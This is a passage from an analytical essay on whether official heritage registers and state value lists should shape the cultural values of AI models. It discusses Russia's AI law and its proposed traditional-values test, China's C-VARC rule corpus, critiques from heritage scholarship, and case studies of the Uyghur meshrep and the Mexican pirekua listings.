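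This is a good argument, but a list can be legitimate without being representative, just as a court ruling can be legitimate even if most people disagree with it. Researchers could test how representative the canon is by asking a sample of Danes what matters to them. Nielsen and colleagues concede that it favours officially approved art over "living, everyday, and subcultural practice" and reflects its selection committee's judgement, which is hard to reconcile with their claim. Researchers could also check whether communities really take part in UNESCO nominations.

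A second difficulty is the word "values". A people may treasure a festival without drawing rules of conduct from it, but the middle version has to assume that readers can find such rules in the entries. To test this, several groups could read the same heritage entries, write down the rules they found, and show the results to practitioners. If the groups produced different rules, the rules would be coming from the readers.

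The last assumption is that approval for one purpose carries over to another. The Danish committees had a mandate to choose works of art, and a community that signs a UNESCO file agrees to a listing, but neither has agreed to instruct a chatbot. More evidence about the selection process won't settle whether this missing agreement matters, though a developer could ask the community for it.

### The state's claim to decide

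Vladimir Putin has made the strong form of the case, citing foreign influence. TV Rain's *Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей в России на соответствие традиционным ценностям* (2026) reports his argument that a model trained on "foreign values" passes them on to people without their noticing. He concluded that Russia should control the safety, quality and behaviour of its own foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which developers build other software.

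The argument can be made without reference to Russia. Every model has some values, and a few companies now choose them. For most countries, most of these companies are foreign, and citizens can't vote them out. Governments already decide what schools teach, and in some countries they are answerable to their citizens. The Danish researchers have much the same worry about foreign assumptions, but this remedy goes much further than theirs.

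The clearest cases, Russia and China, involve official lists of values rather than heritage, so they show what happens when the official source does state values.

### Russia's test for traditional values

Russia adopted Federal Law No. 243-FZ on 26 July 2026. *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026), published by a law firm on sl.legal, describes it as a framework that leaves most details to later regulations. The law covers foundation models with at least a billion parameters. Meduza's *Russia's State Duma passes law regulating AI* (2026) lists respect for "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values" among its principles, next to human rights and respect for free will. Companies and business associations criticised the first draft, and parliament met only some of their objections and kept the reference to traditional values.

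The law creates two special categories, "sovereign" and "national" models. Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) sets out the conditions that both must meet:

- The developer is a Russian company under the control of the Russian state or of a citizen with no other nationality.
- Data storage and the processing of requests take place in Russian-owned data centres in Russia.
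- The model has official confirmation that it complies with Russian law and with traditional Russian spiritual and moral values.

A model is sovereign only if a Russian company develops it at every stage and can reproduce the whole process. A national model may include foreign components if they have an open-source licence. According to an industry source cited by Meduza, the model from the bank Sberbank would qualify as sovereign and the one from the technology company Yandex as national.

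Developers don't have to apply for either status, and foreign models remain legal. But the government can reserve certain uses for sovereign and national models. Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, expect this to affect mainly state information systems but warn that the list of reserved uses may be longer. Models already in use on 1 March 2027 have until September 2032, provided their data stays in Russia.

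Antipov (2026) reports in *Российским ИИ-моделям придется пройти тест на традиционные ценности ради господдержки* that the status also brings advantages in state procurement and access to government data. Education and public services are likely to be the first areas of use. A company that wants to sell a chatbot to Russian schools may therefore have little choice but to take the test.

Antipov adds that officials plan no separate list of values for AI, because presidential decree No. 809, from 2022, already sets out the basic concepts, including civic-mindedness, justice and historical memory. Historical memory is the closest to heritage, and a heritage list could supply examples of what Russians should remember. But the plans reported so far rely on the decree, not on a heritage register.

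As of early December 2026, the confirmation procedure exists only as a draft. The digital ministry published a package of regulations for public comment in late November, according to CNews' *Минцифры предложило правила для развития ИИ в России* (2026). Under the draft that TV Rain found, the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming, part of the Russian Academy of Sciences, would examine the models at the state's expense. Developers would disclose each model's architecture and number of parameters and give the institute unlimited access to it. The institute would then compare the model's replies with reference data, partly using other AI models. The rules should take effect on 1 March 2027.

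The reference answers matter more than the decree. Suppose a pupil asks a chatbot about a great-grandfather whom the Soviet authorities shot in 1937. "Historical memory" could justify either a full account of the terror or one that protects the country's image. The decree's wording allows both, so whoever writes the reference answer has to choose. Antipov says the main unsolved problem is translating such abstract ideas into measurable criteria.

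In August, nobody had decided who would write these answers. Yandex had proposed a national set of test questions, and Аргументы Недели's *Нейросети пропустят через духовно-нравственный фильтр* (2026) describes the argument that followed. The FSB, Russia's security service, wanted the questions kept secret so that developers couldn't train their models to pass. Companies replied that a secret test for each new version would slow them down, since they release one every few weeks. One compromise was an open test for practice and a secret one for the final decision.

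The November draft provides for publishing the test questions and updating them at most once a year. Developers would have months to train on them. In that case, the test would become the real specification of the models' values, and the people who wrote it would have more influence over the models than those who wrote the decree.

### From twelve values to 257,609 rules

A Chinese research project has already moved from abstract values to specific rules. China's core socialist values are twelve official terms. Prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony apply to the nation; freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law to society; and patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendship to individuals. In *C-VARC*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025) drew on earlier literature and consulted experts to divide the twelve into 50 narrower values, then collected rules to go with them.

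A rule of thumb, in their sense, is a short statement that contains an action and a judgement about it. They produced the rules as follows:

1. They took two existing English-language collections of everyday moral rules. Qwen2.5-72B, a Chinese open model, kept 71,411 rules that fitted the official framework.
2. They gathered 232,572 scenarios from Chinese sources, including web pages, the question-and-answer site Zhihu and the newspaper *People's Daily*.
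3. Qwen turned the scenarios into rules. A report of raids on old tombs near a village, for example, became "Raiding ancient tombs is immoral behavior." After filtering, 190,678 of these rules remained.
4. Qwen labelled every rule with the values it expressed.
5. Forty people reviewed a sample of 36,000 rules. They removed any that had nothing to do with the values and rewrote any that were incomplete or conflicted with the framework.
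6. Qwen reviewed the rest in the same way, and a filter took out near-duplicates.

The official list supplied little of the content. Over half of the initial rules came from crawled web pages and 27% from the two English-language collections, while *People's Daily* contributed 3%. The framework determined which rules could stay. An example in the reviewers' instructions replaces a rule that approves of proposing ideas about paying surrogate mothers with "Surrogacy is illegal and seriously violates ethical principles," whereas a survey would have recorded both opinions.

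Such conflicts were rare, with only 204 in the human sample. The reviewers agreed with each other very often, but each spent about three hours on 1,800 rules, or six seconds per rule, which leaves little time for a hard case. They rewrote about 4% of the rules they kept. The published totals imply that Qwen rewrote about 17% of the rest, so the model seems to have reworded rules much more often than the people did.

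Wu and colleagues then tested whether the rules match Chinese opinion. They picked six sensitive themes on which C-VARC and the English-language collections contain opposing rules, and used Qwen to write 170 scenarios. Each scenario had one option based on the C-VARC rule, one based on the opposing rule and one distractor. Seven models and five Chinese annotators chose among the options, and the annotators didn't know where they came from.

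| Theme | Scenarios | C-VARC option chosen, average of seven models | C-VARC option chosen, average of five annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 15 | 99.6% | 100% |
| Suicide | 30 | 95.7% | 96.8% |
| Firearms | 35 | 86.1% | 98.2% |
| Prejudice | 5 | 84.0% | 80.0% |
| Surrogacy | 35 | 72.0% | 96.4% |
| Politics | 50 | 57.1% | 86.0% |

The high scores are weaker evidence than they seem. On drugs, one pair of rules is "Do not sell drugs" and "It's fine to sell drugs." People almost anywhere would choose the first, so agreement is little evidence about Chinese values in particular. Including annotators from another country would have made the comparison far more useful.

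The most revealing theme is politics, where the pairs are mostly about communism, such as "Supporting communism is good" against "You shouldn't try to implement a communist government." Two Chinese models, Qwen2.5 and Doubao, chose the C-VARC option 86% of the time, compared with 29% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 25% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. These models are old, but the gap somewhat supports the claim that a model's origin affects its political answers. The five annotators' rates ranged from 68% to 96%, so even this small group differed noticeably, and it can't represent China.

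Wu and colleagues also searched the corpus for conflicting rules and had Qwen write 404,505 dilemmas from them. In one, a child's wishes conflict with a parent's authority. They gave 10,998 of the dilemmas to 17 models, and at least two models disagreed on 65% of them. Some of the conflicts are weak. For example, an automatic filter counted "Respect everyone" and "You should respect dogs" as a near-certain contradiction. Still, the exercise exposes a gap in the official list. Its twelve values have no order of priority, so a model can't use the list to decide what to do when two of them clash.

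The last experiment concerned training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a larger Chinese model, wrote 5,000 user questions from the names of the values alone and another 5,000 from the names plus a specific rule. It then answered every question without seeing the value or the rule. Two models with eight billion parameters learned from each set and took CMoralEval, a Chinese test of moral judgement:

| Model | No extra training | Questions from value names | Questions from names and rules |
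|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.50 | 83.12 | 86.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.89 | 53.13 | 65.95 |

Training on specific rules worked better than training on abstract value names. For Llama, the difference was almost 13 points, mostly because training on the names made the model worse. The rules added about three points compared with no extra training.

The rules seem to have helped by making the questions more varied and concrete. When Wu and colleagues also showed DeepSeek the rule while it wrote its answers, Qwen scored 84.60 in a single trial, compared with 84.86 without it. The answers therefore came from DeepSeek's existing judgement on topics shaped by the official framework. A government that used this method would be relying heavily on the teacher model's values.

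Wu and colleagues show that an official list can be turned into training data on a large scale, which is only part of what the strong version requires. They don't argue that a state may impose its values. They write that their framework doesn't cover all the values in Chinese society, and they treat the choices of people and models as observations, not as the moral truth.

### What the strong claim depends on

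Putin's premise that a model quietly passes its values on to its users can be tested. Researchers could assign people to models with different leanings and measure their opinions some months later. They could also test the assumption that an official list leads to definite answers by having separate teams write reference answers from decree No. 809. If the teams agreed on most answers, the list would be shaping them. If they didn't, the model's values would depend on which team was chosen.

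Surveys can also show whether citizens share the values on the list. A poor match doesn't necessarily refute the strong version, though, since a state may claim the right to promote values that many people don't hold. Whether it has that right is a question of political philosophy that benchmarks can't settle. The answer may well depend on how the AI is used. A government that buys a chatbot for its tax office can set conditions, as any customer can. It needs a much stronger justification to control what people read when they consult a model in private, especially if they have no safe way to object.

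Even if the claim is correct, it gives a state no particular reason to use a heritage list. A government entitled to define a model's values can write them down directly, as Russia's has done, without inferring them from festivals and crafts. The best reason to prefer a heritage list is that the communities concerned have had a say in it, and that reason is part of the middle version.

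## The case against official lists

Supporters of heritage lists rely heavily on the claim that communities have had a say in them. Critics in archaeology, anthropology and folklore studies doubt that communities have had much say. They also argue that officials who choose, describe and promote a tradition make something new out of it, rather than simply recording what people value. These critics wrote about ministries, museums and UNESCO, so applying their theory to language models requires an extra step.

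### The authorised heritage discourse

Laurajane Smith's *Uses of Heritage* (2006) opens with the words "There is, really, no such thing as heritage." She immediately qualifies this by saying that castles and festivals exist, but have no built-in heritage quality that an expert could discover. She argues that people give them that status and have reasons for doing so.

Smith, an archaeologist, calls the dominant way of talking about heritage the "authorised heritage discourse". By discourse she means a way of speaking that also shapes what people do. If officials describe heritage as old, grand and fragile, they will pay to repair castles, and the public will learn to associate heritage with castles. People who talk this way favour monuments, great age, expert judgement, social consensus and nation building. Smith traces this discourse to nineteenth-century Europe, where nationalism was rising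 and scholars wanted to protect old buildings.

Smith thinks this discourse has two main effects. Heritage comes to seem a matter of the past, although the choice of what to preserve reflects present-day values. Experts also gain the authority to explain what heritage means, while everyone else becomes their audience. People do challenge the experts, but usually only over how to manage or interpret one site. Smith admits that her picture is generalised and that the discourse varies more between times and places than she describes.

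In *Intangible Heritage* (2015), Smith reviews other scholars' findings and concludes that less had changed under the 2003 Convention than people had hoped. The Convention seemed to answer this criticism because it covers living practices and defines heritage by what communities recognise as theirs. But governments still control nominations and bring in experts to vouch for a community's heritage. Many communities regard consultation as box-ticking, and Smith writes that without negotiation it is "simply an exercise in canvassing opinion".

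China now has dozens of entries on UNESCO's intangible heritage list, including Tibetan opera, a minority's art. These entries count against one of Smith's claims. She quotes a phrase from a 2004 essay by the folklorist Barbara Kirshenblatt-Gimblett about a list of heritage that is "not indigenous, not minority, and not non-Western", reads it as a prediction about the UNESCO list, and suggests that it may have come true. The more defensible complaint is about who presents minority heritage, and why. Smith cites the legal scholar Lucas Lixinski, who thinks the Tibetan entry could be a gesture of inclusion or a way to absorb Tibetan identity into a Chinese one.

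### What listing creates

Kirshenblatt-Gimblett (1995), in *Theorizing Heritage*, defines heritage as "a mode of cultural production in the present that has recourse to the past", meaning that people use old material to make something new. One of her examples is a historic telephone box in Palmerston North, New Zealand. The city protects it and includes it on a heritage trail, but nobody can make a call from it. Its windows display advertisements for Harcourts, an estate agent in business since 1888, which is older than the box but isn't on the trail.

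The telephone box used to carry calls, and now it shows visitors what such boxes were like. It is still genuine, and Kirshenblatt-Gimblett says that heritage need not be inauthentic or invented.

Her example of the Hasidic Jews she did research among is more relevant to values. They disliked the idea of scholars studying their plays for the festival of Purim as folklore. They see the plays as part of a life of faith, and think anyone who treats the plays as folklore has already stopped believing. A file could describe the costumes and plot accurately and still leave out what the performers care about most.

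Kirshenblatt-Gimblett applied the idea to UNESCO's lists in her 2004 essay. According to Pfeilstetter's *Culture in Heritage* (2017), she argues that inscribing a practice turns it into a "metacultural artefact", something made out of culture to represent it. A village festival is culture, while the nomination file, the photographs and the official celebration of the listing are metacultural. According to the abstract of the essay's French version, she also holds that valuing and regulating a tradition in this way changes its relationship to the people identified with it.

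She adds that a vital tradition doesn't need safeguarding and that safeguarding can't help a nearly dead one. But many traditions fall between the two, such as a craft with forty skilled workers and no apprentices. The Brazilian element that moved off the urgent list looks like a counterexample, although something other than safeguarding may have improved its prospects.

Valdimar Hafstein, a folklorist at the University of Iceland, was in his country's delegation to the committee that drafted the Convention. In an interview for the Library of Congress' *Folklife at the International Level* (2018), he compares heritage to the environment. Rivers and air existed long before anyone spoke of "the environment", but the term connected them and gave people a cause to organise around. "Intangible heritage" did the same for songs, carving and healing dances. People began to describe their own customs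 with the term, and governments began to promote and teach those customs. Hafstein concludes that "all heritage is change", because this changed how people related to their customs and therefore changed the customs too.

He also examined a story that UN officials like to tell about the Convention's origins. In 1970 Simon and Garfunkel released a version of "El Condor Pasa", an Andean tune, and no royalties went to the communities it supposedly came from. Three years later Bolivia's foreign minister wrote to UNESCO to ask for international protection of folk music, dance and craft. The story is usually told as one of a government defending its people's music against the record industry. Hafstein found the letter in UNESCO's archive and looked into its background. The minister served a military dictatorship that oppressed and dispossessed Bolivia's indigenous peoples.

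A government can therefore protect a people's music while it mistreats the people. Hafstein's *Making Intangible Heritage* (2018) has a chapter subtitled "Protection as Dispossession". Still, a bad regime's letter from 1973 is poor evidence of what governments want from the lists today. Hafstein calls the Convention flawed and "sometimes counter-productive", but he thinks it can help people create and share culture.

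### Culture as a possession

In *Nationalism and the Politics of Culture in Quebec* (1988), the anthropologist Richard Handler offers an explanation of why states want such lists. He describes how nationalists imagine the nation as a kind of person that owns a culture the way a person owns things. On this view, the nation can prove that it exists by showing what it owns, so its government compiles inventories, passes laws to protect heritage and displays its treasures.

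Official lists can treat culture as a possession with an owner and a clear boundary, but culture often has neither. A dance that people perform on both sides of a border becomes a problem if each country has to show that the dance is its own. A developer who asks for "Danish values" or "Ethiopian values" makes much the same assumption about values. UNESCO's lists don't always require a single owner, however. In 2009, UNESCO added Nowruz, the spring New Year festival, to its Representative List as the shared heritage of several countries, including Iran, India and Turkey.

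### The argument in five steps

None of these writers makes an argument about AI, but their ideas combine into one:

1. Listing is selection for present purposes.
2. States and experts do most of the selecting, and their purposes often differ from those of the bearers who practise the tradition.
3. Those purposes affect which practices get onto the list and what the entries include.
4. Listing changes how people relate to a practice, and the practice may come to resemble its entry.
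5. A model given the list learns the selectors' purposes.

The argument against official heritage lists is that a model that takes its cultural values from one will follow the values of the people who made the list, which may differ from those of the people it describes.

A list involves selection almost by definition, but which purposes guide the selection is an empirical question. The other four premises are also empirical.

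The purposes of official lists can change with political fashion. In *Will Heritage Save Us?*, Bortolotto (2025) draws on long fieldwork around the Convention to describe how sustainable development has become part of heritage work. A ministry drafting a nomination today has good reason to mention ecology, even if the practitioners would not have.

The obvious reply is that every source of values involves selection. A polling company chooses the questions, and an anthropologist chooses whom to interview and what to write down. Even a developer who consults a community has to decide whom to invite. If selection for present-day purposes were enough to disqualify a source, it would disqualify all of them. The critics therefore need to show that the people who compile heritage lists have the wrong purposes, or that those purposes distort the entries.

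Smith gives one example of the evidence they need. The Mevlevi Sema is the ceremony of the whirling dervishes, which UNESCO recognised in 2005. Sheenagh Pietrobruno, a media scholar, studied YouTube videos of it and found that they revealed gender issues that UNESCO's official documentation didn't identify. A model that learned about the ceremony only from the official text would miss them. This is a single case, and an omission from a short text may have an innocent explanation. A stronger test would compare a random sample of entries with accounts the bearers wrote independently. The history of particular nominations is also relevant to this premise, because communities and governments have sometimes wanted different things.

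Christoph Brumann, an anthropologist at the Max Planck Institute for Social Anthropology, has warned against settling such questions in advance. His 2014 paper "Heritage agnosticism" proposes a position between believers, who take the value of heritage for granted, and atheists, who want to expose it as an illusion. An agnostic investigates whether listing is harmful or the people involved are insincere, rather than presuming either.

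This correction is useful because mixed motives are normal. A ministry may want tourists and also admire the dance. The dancers may want the income, or they may want the state to recognise them. Smith herself argues that marginalised groups use heritage to claim recognition and a share of resources. The bearers of a tradition can therefore have political purposes as much as the state can.

Brumann's agnosticism removes a presumption against the lists without creating one in their favour. In the introduction to *UNESCO World Heritage*, he and Berliner criticise the system for listing sites as a "breathless bureaucratic machinery" with little time for fundamental questions.

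Critics' premise that practices come to resemble their entries on official lists needs to be tested by fieldwork. If it is true, the entries become more accurate descriptions of what people now do. Critics can still object to how a practice changed, but they can no longer say that a model learning from its entry has learned something false about it.

The last premise, about what a model learns, is the weakest because it treats a selection and the purpose behind it as the same thing. Children who learn a national anthem don't automatically learn why a government chose it. Likewise, a model that can name the Sidama New Year festival has learned a fact that somebody considered worth listing, but not why. The filters used to build photograph questions from UNESCO's lists also removed most of the language about solidarity and community, which might have conveyed the selectors' purposes to a model.

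A model trained on heritage entries probably picks up the selectors' emphasis. If a user asks what matters to the Sidama, the model is likely to mention the festival before farming or land rights, because the entries do. It may also adopt the entries' harmonious tone. The strength of these effects will depend on what other text the model is trained on and how the developer turns the entries into training data.

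The premise would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could train one copy of a model on the official entries for twenty traditions and another on accounts by the traditions' bearers. They would then ask both copies for advice on the same situations and have bearers judge the answers without knowing which copy wrote them. If the bearers had no preference, the selectors' purposes would matter much less than the critics fear. If they clearly preferred the second copy's answers, the critics would have their best evidence so far.

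### The same complaint about AI benchmarks

Some AI researchers have reached similar conclusions by a different route. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, examined 20 benchmarks that developers use to assess models on culture, morality or bias. They sorted them by what each one takes culture to be:

- knowledge, such as facts about food and holidays
- preference, meaning attitudes that a group shares
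- dynamics, or how people act and speak in a particular situation
- bias, which covers stereotypes and the harm they do

Most prominent benchmarks treat culture as knowledge or preference, whereas anthropologists see it as something that changes, depends on the situation and is open to dispute.

The researchers chose the benchmarks by hand and don't claim that they are representative. They identified six recurring flaws, and a table in AlKhamissi and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the paper marks which benchmarks have which. It has 21 rows, although the text speaks of 20 benchmarks:

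| Flaw | Benchmarks with the flaw, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Relies on sources that favour Western, urban and highly online people | 20 |
| Lets a few annotators stand for a whole group | 16 |
| Reduces moral judgement to survey scales or simple choices | 7 |
| Treats a country as a culture | 6 |
| Assumes that the group agrees | 6 |
| Leaves out context | 4 |

By a rough count, fewer than a third of the benchmarks in this sample equate cultures with countries, a common complaint about such benchmarks. The table doesn't mark NormAd as treating countries as cultures, even though NormAd tests etiquette in 75 countries. It also includes CoCo-LM, which is a method for pretraining language models, not a cultural benchmark. The table is best read as the informed opinion of a few specialists.

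Few of these benchmarks use official heritage, but a heritage list can be checked for the same six flaws. It would probably be better at representing cultures that don't match national borders, since many entries concern a smaller group, such as the Sidama, or a tradition that crosses borders, such as Nowruz. It also doesn't depend on who posts on Reddit. It would be worse at representing disagreement, because nominations document consent but not dissent. AlKhamissi and colleagues want benchmarks to record disagreement as data, and a developer who used only nomination files would have very little to record.

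AlKhamissi and colleagues also point out that every account of a culture is written from a particular position, and they want researchers to state their assumptions. Their point supports the reply that all sources involve selection, whether they come from anthropologists or ministries.

Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, come closest to the claim that a model learns the selectors' purposes. Their paper is an essay and is not based on a review or experiment. They argue that developers rarely define what a culturally aligned answer would look like. In practice, an answer counts as aligned if it resembles whatever facts and assumptions somebody has compiled, such as the location of Singapore's Merlion statue or the statement that Singaporeans value being on time. Whoever compiles this material therefore defines the goal, perhaps without meaning to.

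Their alternative draws on the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who pointed out that a wink and a twitch are the same eyelid movement but have quite different meanings. Orlowski and colleagues want models to respond to this kind of meaning, using the context a user provides. Suppose a user in China writes that the food is getting cold and that her grandmother is on the phone but has waved at everyone to start. A model that applies the rule about waiting for the eldest would tell the family to wait, even though the grandmother has just signaled them to start.

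Orlowski and colleagues conclude from this that cultural alignment exists only in individual interactions and that general-purpose benchmarks can't establish it. That seems right in the grandmother's case, but a developer still has to decide which of two models to release. They suggest feedback from diverse users and ethnographic study of real conversations. Both would catch mistakes that a quiz misses, but they are slow, and somebody again has to choose the users.

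The lack of definitions extends well beyond work on culture. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, annotated 94 research papers on aligning AI with human values. Most of the papers didn't define values and relied on preferences instead, which can reduce a complicated idea to a choice between two answers. An official list has the advantage that readers can at least see what is on it and argue about it.

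In *Anthropology for AI*, Schmer-Galunder proposes asking developers who say they align AI with human values "whose values, defined by whom, serving what purposes". A UNESCO nomination names the state and the community behind it but tells us less about their purposes, because every successful nomination has to give the same official reasons, visibility and dialogue, even when the state mainly wants more tourists.

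## Who decides what is nominated?

Only a state can submit a UNESCO nomination, but the file must also name a community and include evidence of its consent. The histories of practices from China, Mexico and Turkey that UNESCO listed in November 2010 suggest that a developer may still not learn the views of both the state and the community, for a different reason in each country.

### A gathering with its own court

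The Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people who speak a Turkic language and live mainly in Xinjiang, in north-west China. At their community gatherings, called meshrep, guests eat, play music, joke, tell stories and typically hold an informal court. *The Complicity of Heritage* (Harris and Elkun, 2023) quotes an exile who regards the meshrep as "an unofficial form of self-government" that helps a community deal with its own social problems. Rachel Harris is an ethnomusicologist at SOAS, University of London, and Aziz Isa Elkun is a poet from the region. Their publisher, the Uyghur Human Rights Project, is an advocacy organisation.

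Exiles mention this side of the meshrep, and so does City News Service, a Chinese outlet, which describes guests learning customary rules and a host settling disputes. The court is the most useful part of the tradition for a developer looking for values, because someone there has to apply rules of conduct to real quarrels.

It is also the part that worried the authorities. In the mid-1990s, activists in the northern city of Ghulja revived the meshrep to keep young men away from alcohol, drugs and crime. They encouraged a devout Muslim life and organised competitive sports. Local officials suppressed the movement, which led to protests. In February 1997, police shot at demonstrators and arrested thousands of people. The chairman of the regional People's Congress then said that "healthy" gatherings enriched people's cultural and recreational life, while separatists used "unhealthy" ones for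 illegal religious activities.

Jay Dautcher, an anthropologist who wrote a book about a Uyghur community in Xinjiang, rejected this distinction. He argued that the state felt threatened by any community activism that it did not start and control. If he was right, the state could consider even an entirely secular gathering unhealthy.

### The nomination and the objection

China submitted its file on the meshrep in 2009, the year of deadly ethnic violence and mass arrests in Ürümchi, the regional capital. According to Harris and Elkun, the file presented the meshrep as purely secular and emphasised music and dance, even though the grassroots version they consider most significant, in Ghulja, was a religious revival.

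Harris assessed the file for UNESCO as an official examiner and objected to it. In a 2021 Taipei Times article, she recalls reasoning that the meshrep could only survive "by folkloric presentation", meaning that the plan would preserve a show. Her original assessment would be better evidence than a remark made more than ten years later, but the remark fits what she has published since.

UNESCO nevertheless put the meshrep on its list of heritage in need of urgent safeguarding on 17 November 2010. The World Uyghur Congress, an exile organisation, welcomed the decision. In a press release reproduced in UNPO's *East Turkestan* (2010), it took the listing as a sign of how endangered Uyghur traditions were. But it questioned the intentions of Beijing, which had submitted the file, and doubted that Beijing would protect the meshrep.

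### From courtyard to stage

After the 2009 violence, ordinary Uyghurs gradually lost the freedom to organise a meshrep, according to Tahir Imin, an exile whom Harris and Elkun interviewed. He says a regional television channel charged cities and counties 100,000 yuan (nearly $15,000) for the right to hold each televised meshrep. A county had to ask the prefecture first, then the regional government. Officials travelled to towns and villages to watch the performers and discuss their songs and clothes.

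Some local governments used the meshrep in political campaigns. In late 2014, Uyghur-language media reported on a "weekly meshrep to tackle extremism" in Aqsu Prefecture. The governor of one county there wrote on his blog that his government had organised events to drive out extremist religious ideas. Residents had to dance in public at these events. Professional troupes also developed stage versions, one of which, "Forever Meshrep", has toured internationally since 2013. The Taipei Times article describes state-approved meshrep centres in villages, with slogans such as "Everyone let's dance" on the walls.

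People who had run their own gatherings went to prison. Harris and Elkun cite reports by Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster funded by the US government, on a meshrep group in Kashgar that raised money for charity. The authorities detained 16 of its members in May 2017 and later sentenced 14 of them. One was the head of the city's transport department. In Ghulja, a man who had served 18 years for his part in the 1990s movement received another 18-year sentence.

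China's controls on grassroots gatherings seem to have tightened over several years, with the mass arrests in 2017. The Taipei Times article oversimplifies this when it says that China "promptly banned grassroots gatherings" after the listing. Imin dates the loss of freedom from the violence of July 2009, before UNESCO's decision, and two other interviewees remember a well-known sports organiser holding gatherings for university teachers in 2013. The charges against the Kashgar group also concerned meetings before 2014, so its members had evidently managed to meet for some time.

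The listing probably didn't cause the arrests either. Officials had been suppressing independent gatherings since the 1990s, and the later campaigns also targeted public prayer, shrine festivals and football matches. But the listing let the government present itself as the meshrep's protector while imprisoning people who held meshreps.

### China's account

China's government gives its version in its third report on the meshrep, which is summarised in UNESCO's *Examination of the reports by States Parties on the current status* (2023). The government says that people now hold the gatherings more often. It reports 483 "representative bearers", 59 more than in its previous report, and says the state helps to pay for their instruments and costumes. It also says that more than 30 communities and 21 folk clubs and associations take part in safeguarding, and that bearers and local people contributed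 to the new ten-year plan through a survey, field visits and consultations.

In *Uyghur Heritage under China's "Antireligious Extremism" Campaigns*, Harris writes that the government justifies managing all this so closely by arguing that Uyghur culture needs protection from religious extremists and hostile foreign forces. The government can also point to UNESCO's approval. In Xinhua's *UNESCO official hails China as exemplar in safeguarding intangible cultural heritage* (2026), UNESCO's assistant director-general for culture names community involvement as one of two areas in which China stands out, though he was speaking about the whole country, at a meeting China was hosting.

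The number of bearers can't settle the disagreement. The 483 are people the state has recognised, and it evaluates their work before continuing to support them. The figure doesn't include people who might want to hold a meshrep without permission.

The critics' evidence also varies in quality. Dautcher's analysis of the 1990s comes from a scholarly study of the region, while Imin's account of the permits is one exile's testimony. Most of the reports of individual arrests come from a single broadcaster. The campaign in Aqsu is better documented, since an official described part of it and Harris analysed it in an academic journal. The UN human rights office, which is neither Uyghur nor Chinese, concluded in 2022 that the wider campaign had restricted practices that are part of Uyghur identity and cultural life.

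New fieldwork could resolve some of the remaining doubts, but hardly anyone can do it. Rahile Dawut, the Uyghur folklorist who edited a series of books on the meshrep, disappeared into detention in 2017.

The two sides agree that the meshrep is often reduced to a show. In its own report, as UNESCO summarises it, China admits that the meshrep "tends to be simplified to a singing and dancing performance" and that young people don't fully understand its meaning. In its draft decision on the report, UNESCO warns against tourist shows that take the practice out of its context and against bearers depending on outside evaluation. Harris, as an examiner, had predicted roughly this.

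The 2023 summary also contains a few clues about who has been describing the tradition. It says that people transmit "knowledge, experience and ethics" at a meshrep, but it doesn't mention a court, a dispute or Islam. Its list of annual occasions for a meshrep begins with the Spring Festival, which is Chinese New Year, and the Lantern Festival, which ends the New Year celebrations. Morgret (2018), in *Extracting Cultural Resources*, another report for the Uyghur Human Rights Project, had said that officials were pressing Uyghurs to celebrate Chinese New Year. Some Uyghurs may well choose to hold a meshrep then, but a model trained on the summary would learn only that they hold one, and nothing about the official pressure.

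### A state with declared purposes

China's law is unusually explicit about what the government wants from heritage lists. According to Harris and Elkun, the 2011 law on intangible heritage specifies that protection should strengthen people's identification with the Chinese nation and promote national cohesion and social harmony. Morgret adds that the state controls selection at the county, city, provincial and national levels, and that "excellence" is one of the criteria, although UNESCO's system is not supposed to rank cultures.

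These purposes favour a cheerful dance over a village court. They don't make everything in the register false, and Harris cautions that heritage in China is "not a purely top-down government initiative", because many people care about it. Morgret thinks Uyghur artists and scholars once kept some control over their traditions within the official system, but complains that they have since lost most of it.

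Another entry from the same region shows how much the nominating state matters. *Manas* is an epic poem about the history of the Kyrgyz people, some of whom live in Xinjiang. UNESCO listed it in 2009 on China's nomination, which caused controversy in Kyrgyzstan. In 2013 Kyrgyzstan obtained a separate listing for the epic trilogy that begins with *Manas*. A developer who searches the lists for Kyrgyz heritage will find overlapping material described by two governments. Two accounts are better than one, but the second exists only because the Kyrgyz have a state of their own. The Uyghurs have no state that could have submitted a second file on the meshrep.

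### Singers who read about it in the press

The pirekua is a traditional song of the P'urhépecha, an indigenous people in the Mexican state of Michoacán. UNESCO added it to the Representative List on 16 November 2010. The sociologist Georgina Flores Mercado found that the P'urhépecha communities had been neither informed nor consulted. In *Las instituciones frente a la declaratoria de la pirekua*, she attributes the conflict that followed to this omission.

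Michoacán's tourism ministry led the nomination. Flores Mercado (2014) reports in *This is the pirekua…* that many singers, composers and musicians concluded that the motive was more economic than cultural. At a meeting in 2011, singers issued a declaration that called the listing enormously important for the pirekua. But they objected because nobody had obtained the free, prior and informed consent of the singers, the musicians or the P'urhépecha people in general.

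The P'urhépecha were divided over it. Some musicians and the state government welcomed the news, while the opposition came mainly from rural communities, according to Flores Mercado in *Nos robaron a la novia* ("They stole our bride"). There are more than 100,000 P'urhépecha, so no ministry could have asked everyone, and the result depended on whom it approached. A signature from a musician who performs for tourists in the state capital could be sincere and still be little evidence of what a village singer thought.

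The dispute over UNESCO's listing of the pirekua has continued. Particle.news' *Purépecha Musicians Urge UNESCO Delisting of Pirekua After 15 Years* reports that singers, musicians and other community members met in the town of Cherán on 9 November, apparently in 2025, and agreed to ask for its removal from the list. Many said they had learned of the inscription from the press. They also alleged that state tourism and culture offices had carried out the safeguarding work that Mexico reported to UNESCO, using performers who were not P'urhépecha. Particle.news is an aggregator, so these details need confirmation, but they are consistent with the complaints about ownership and authorship in Flores Mercado's *Patrimonio inmaterial y propiedad intelectual en la tradición lírico-musical de los p'urhépecha* (2025).

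Mexico's government did not ban the song or imprison people for singing it. The singers could meet, publish a declaration and complain, so outsiders know about their objections. The lack of similar protests inside Xinjiang is therefore very weak evidence that Uyghurs there are content with their listing.

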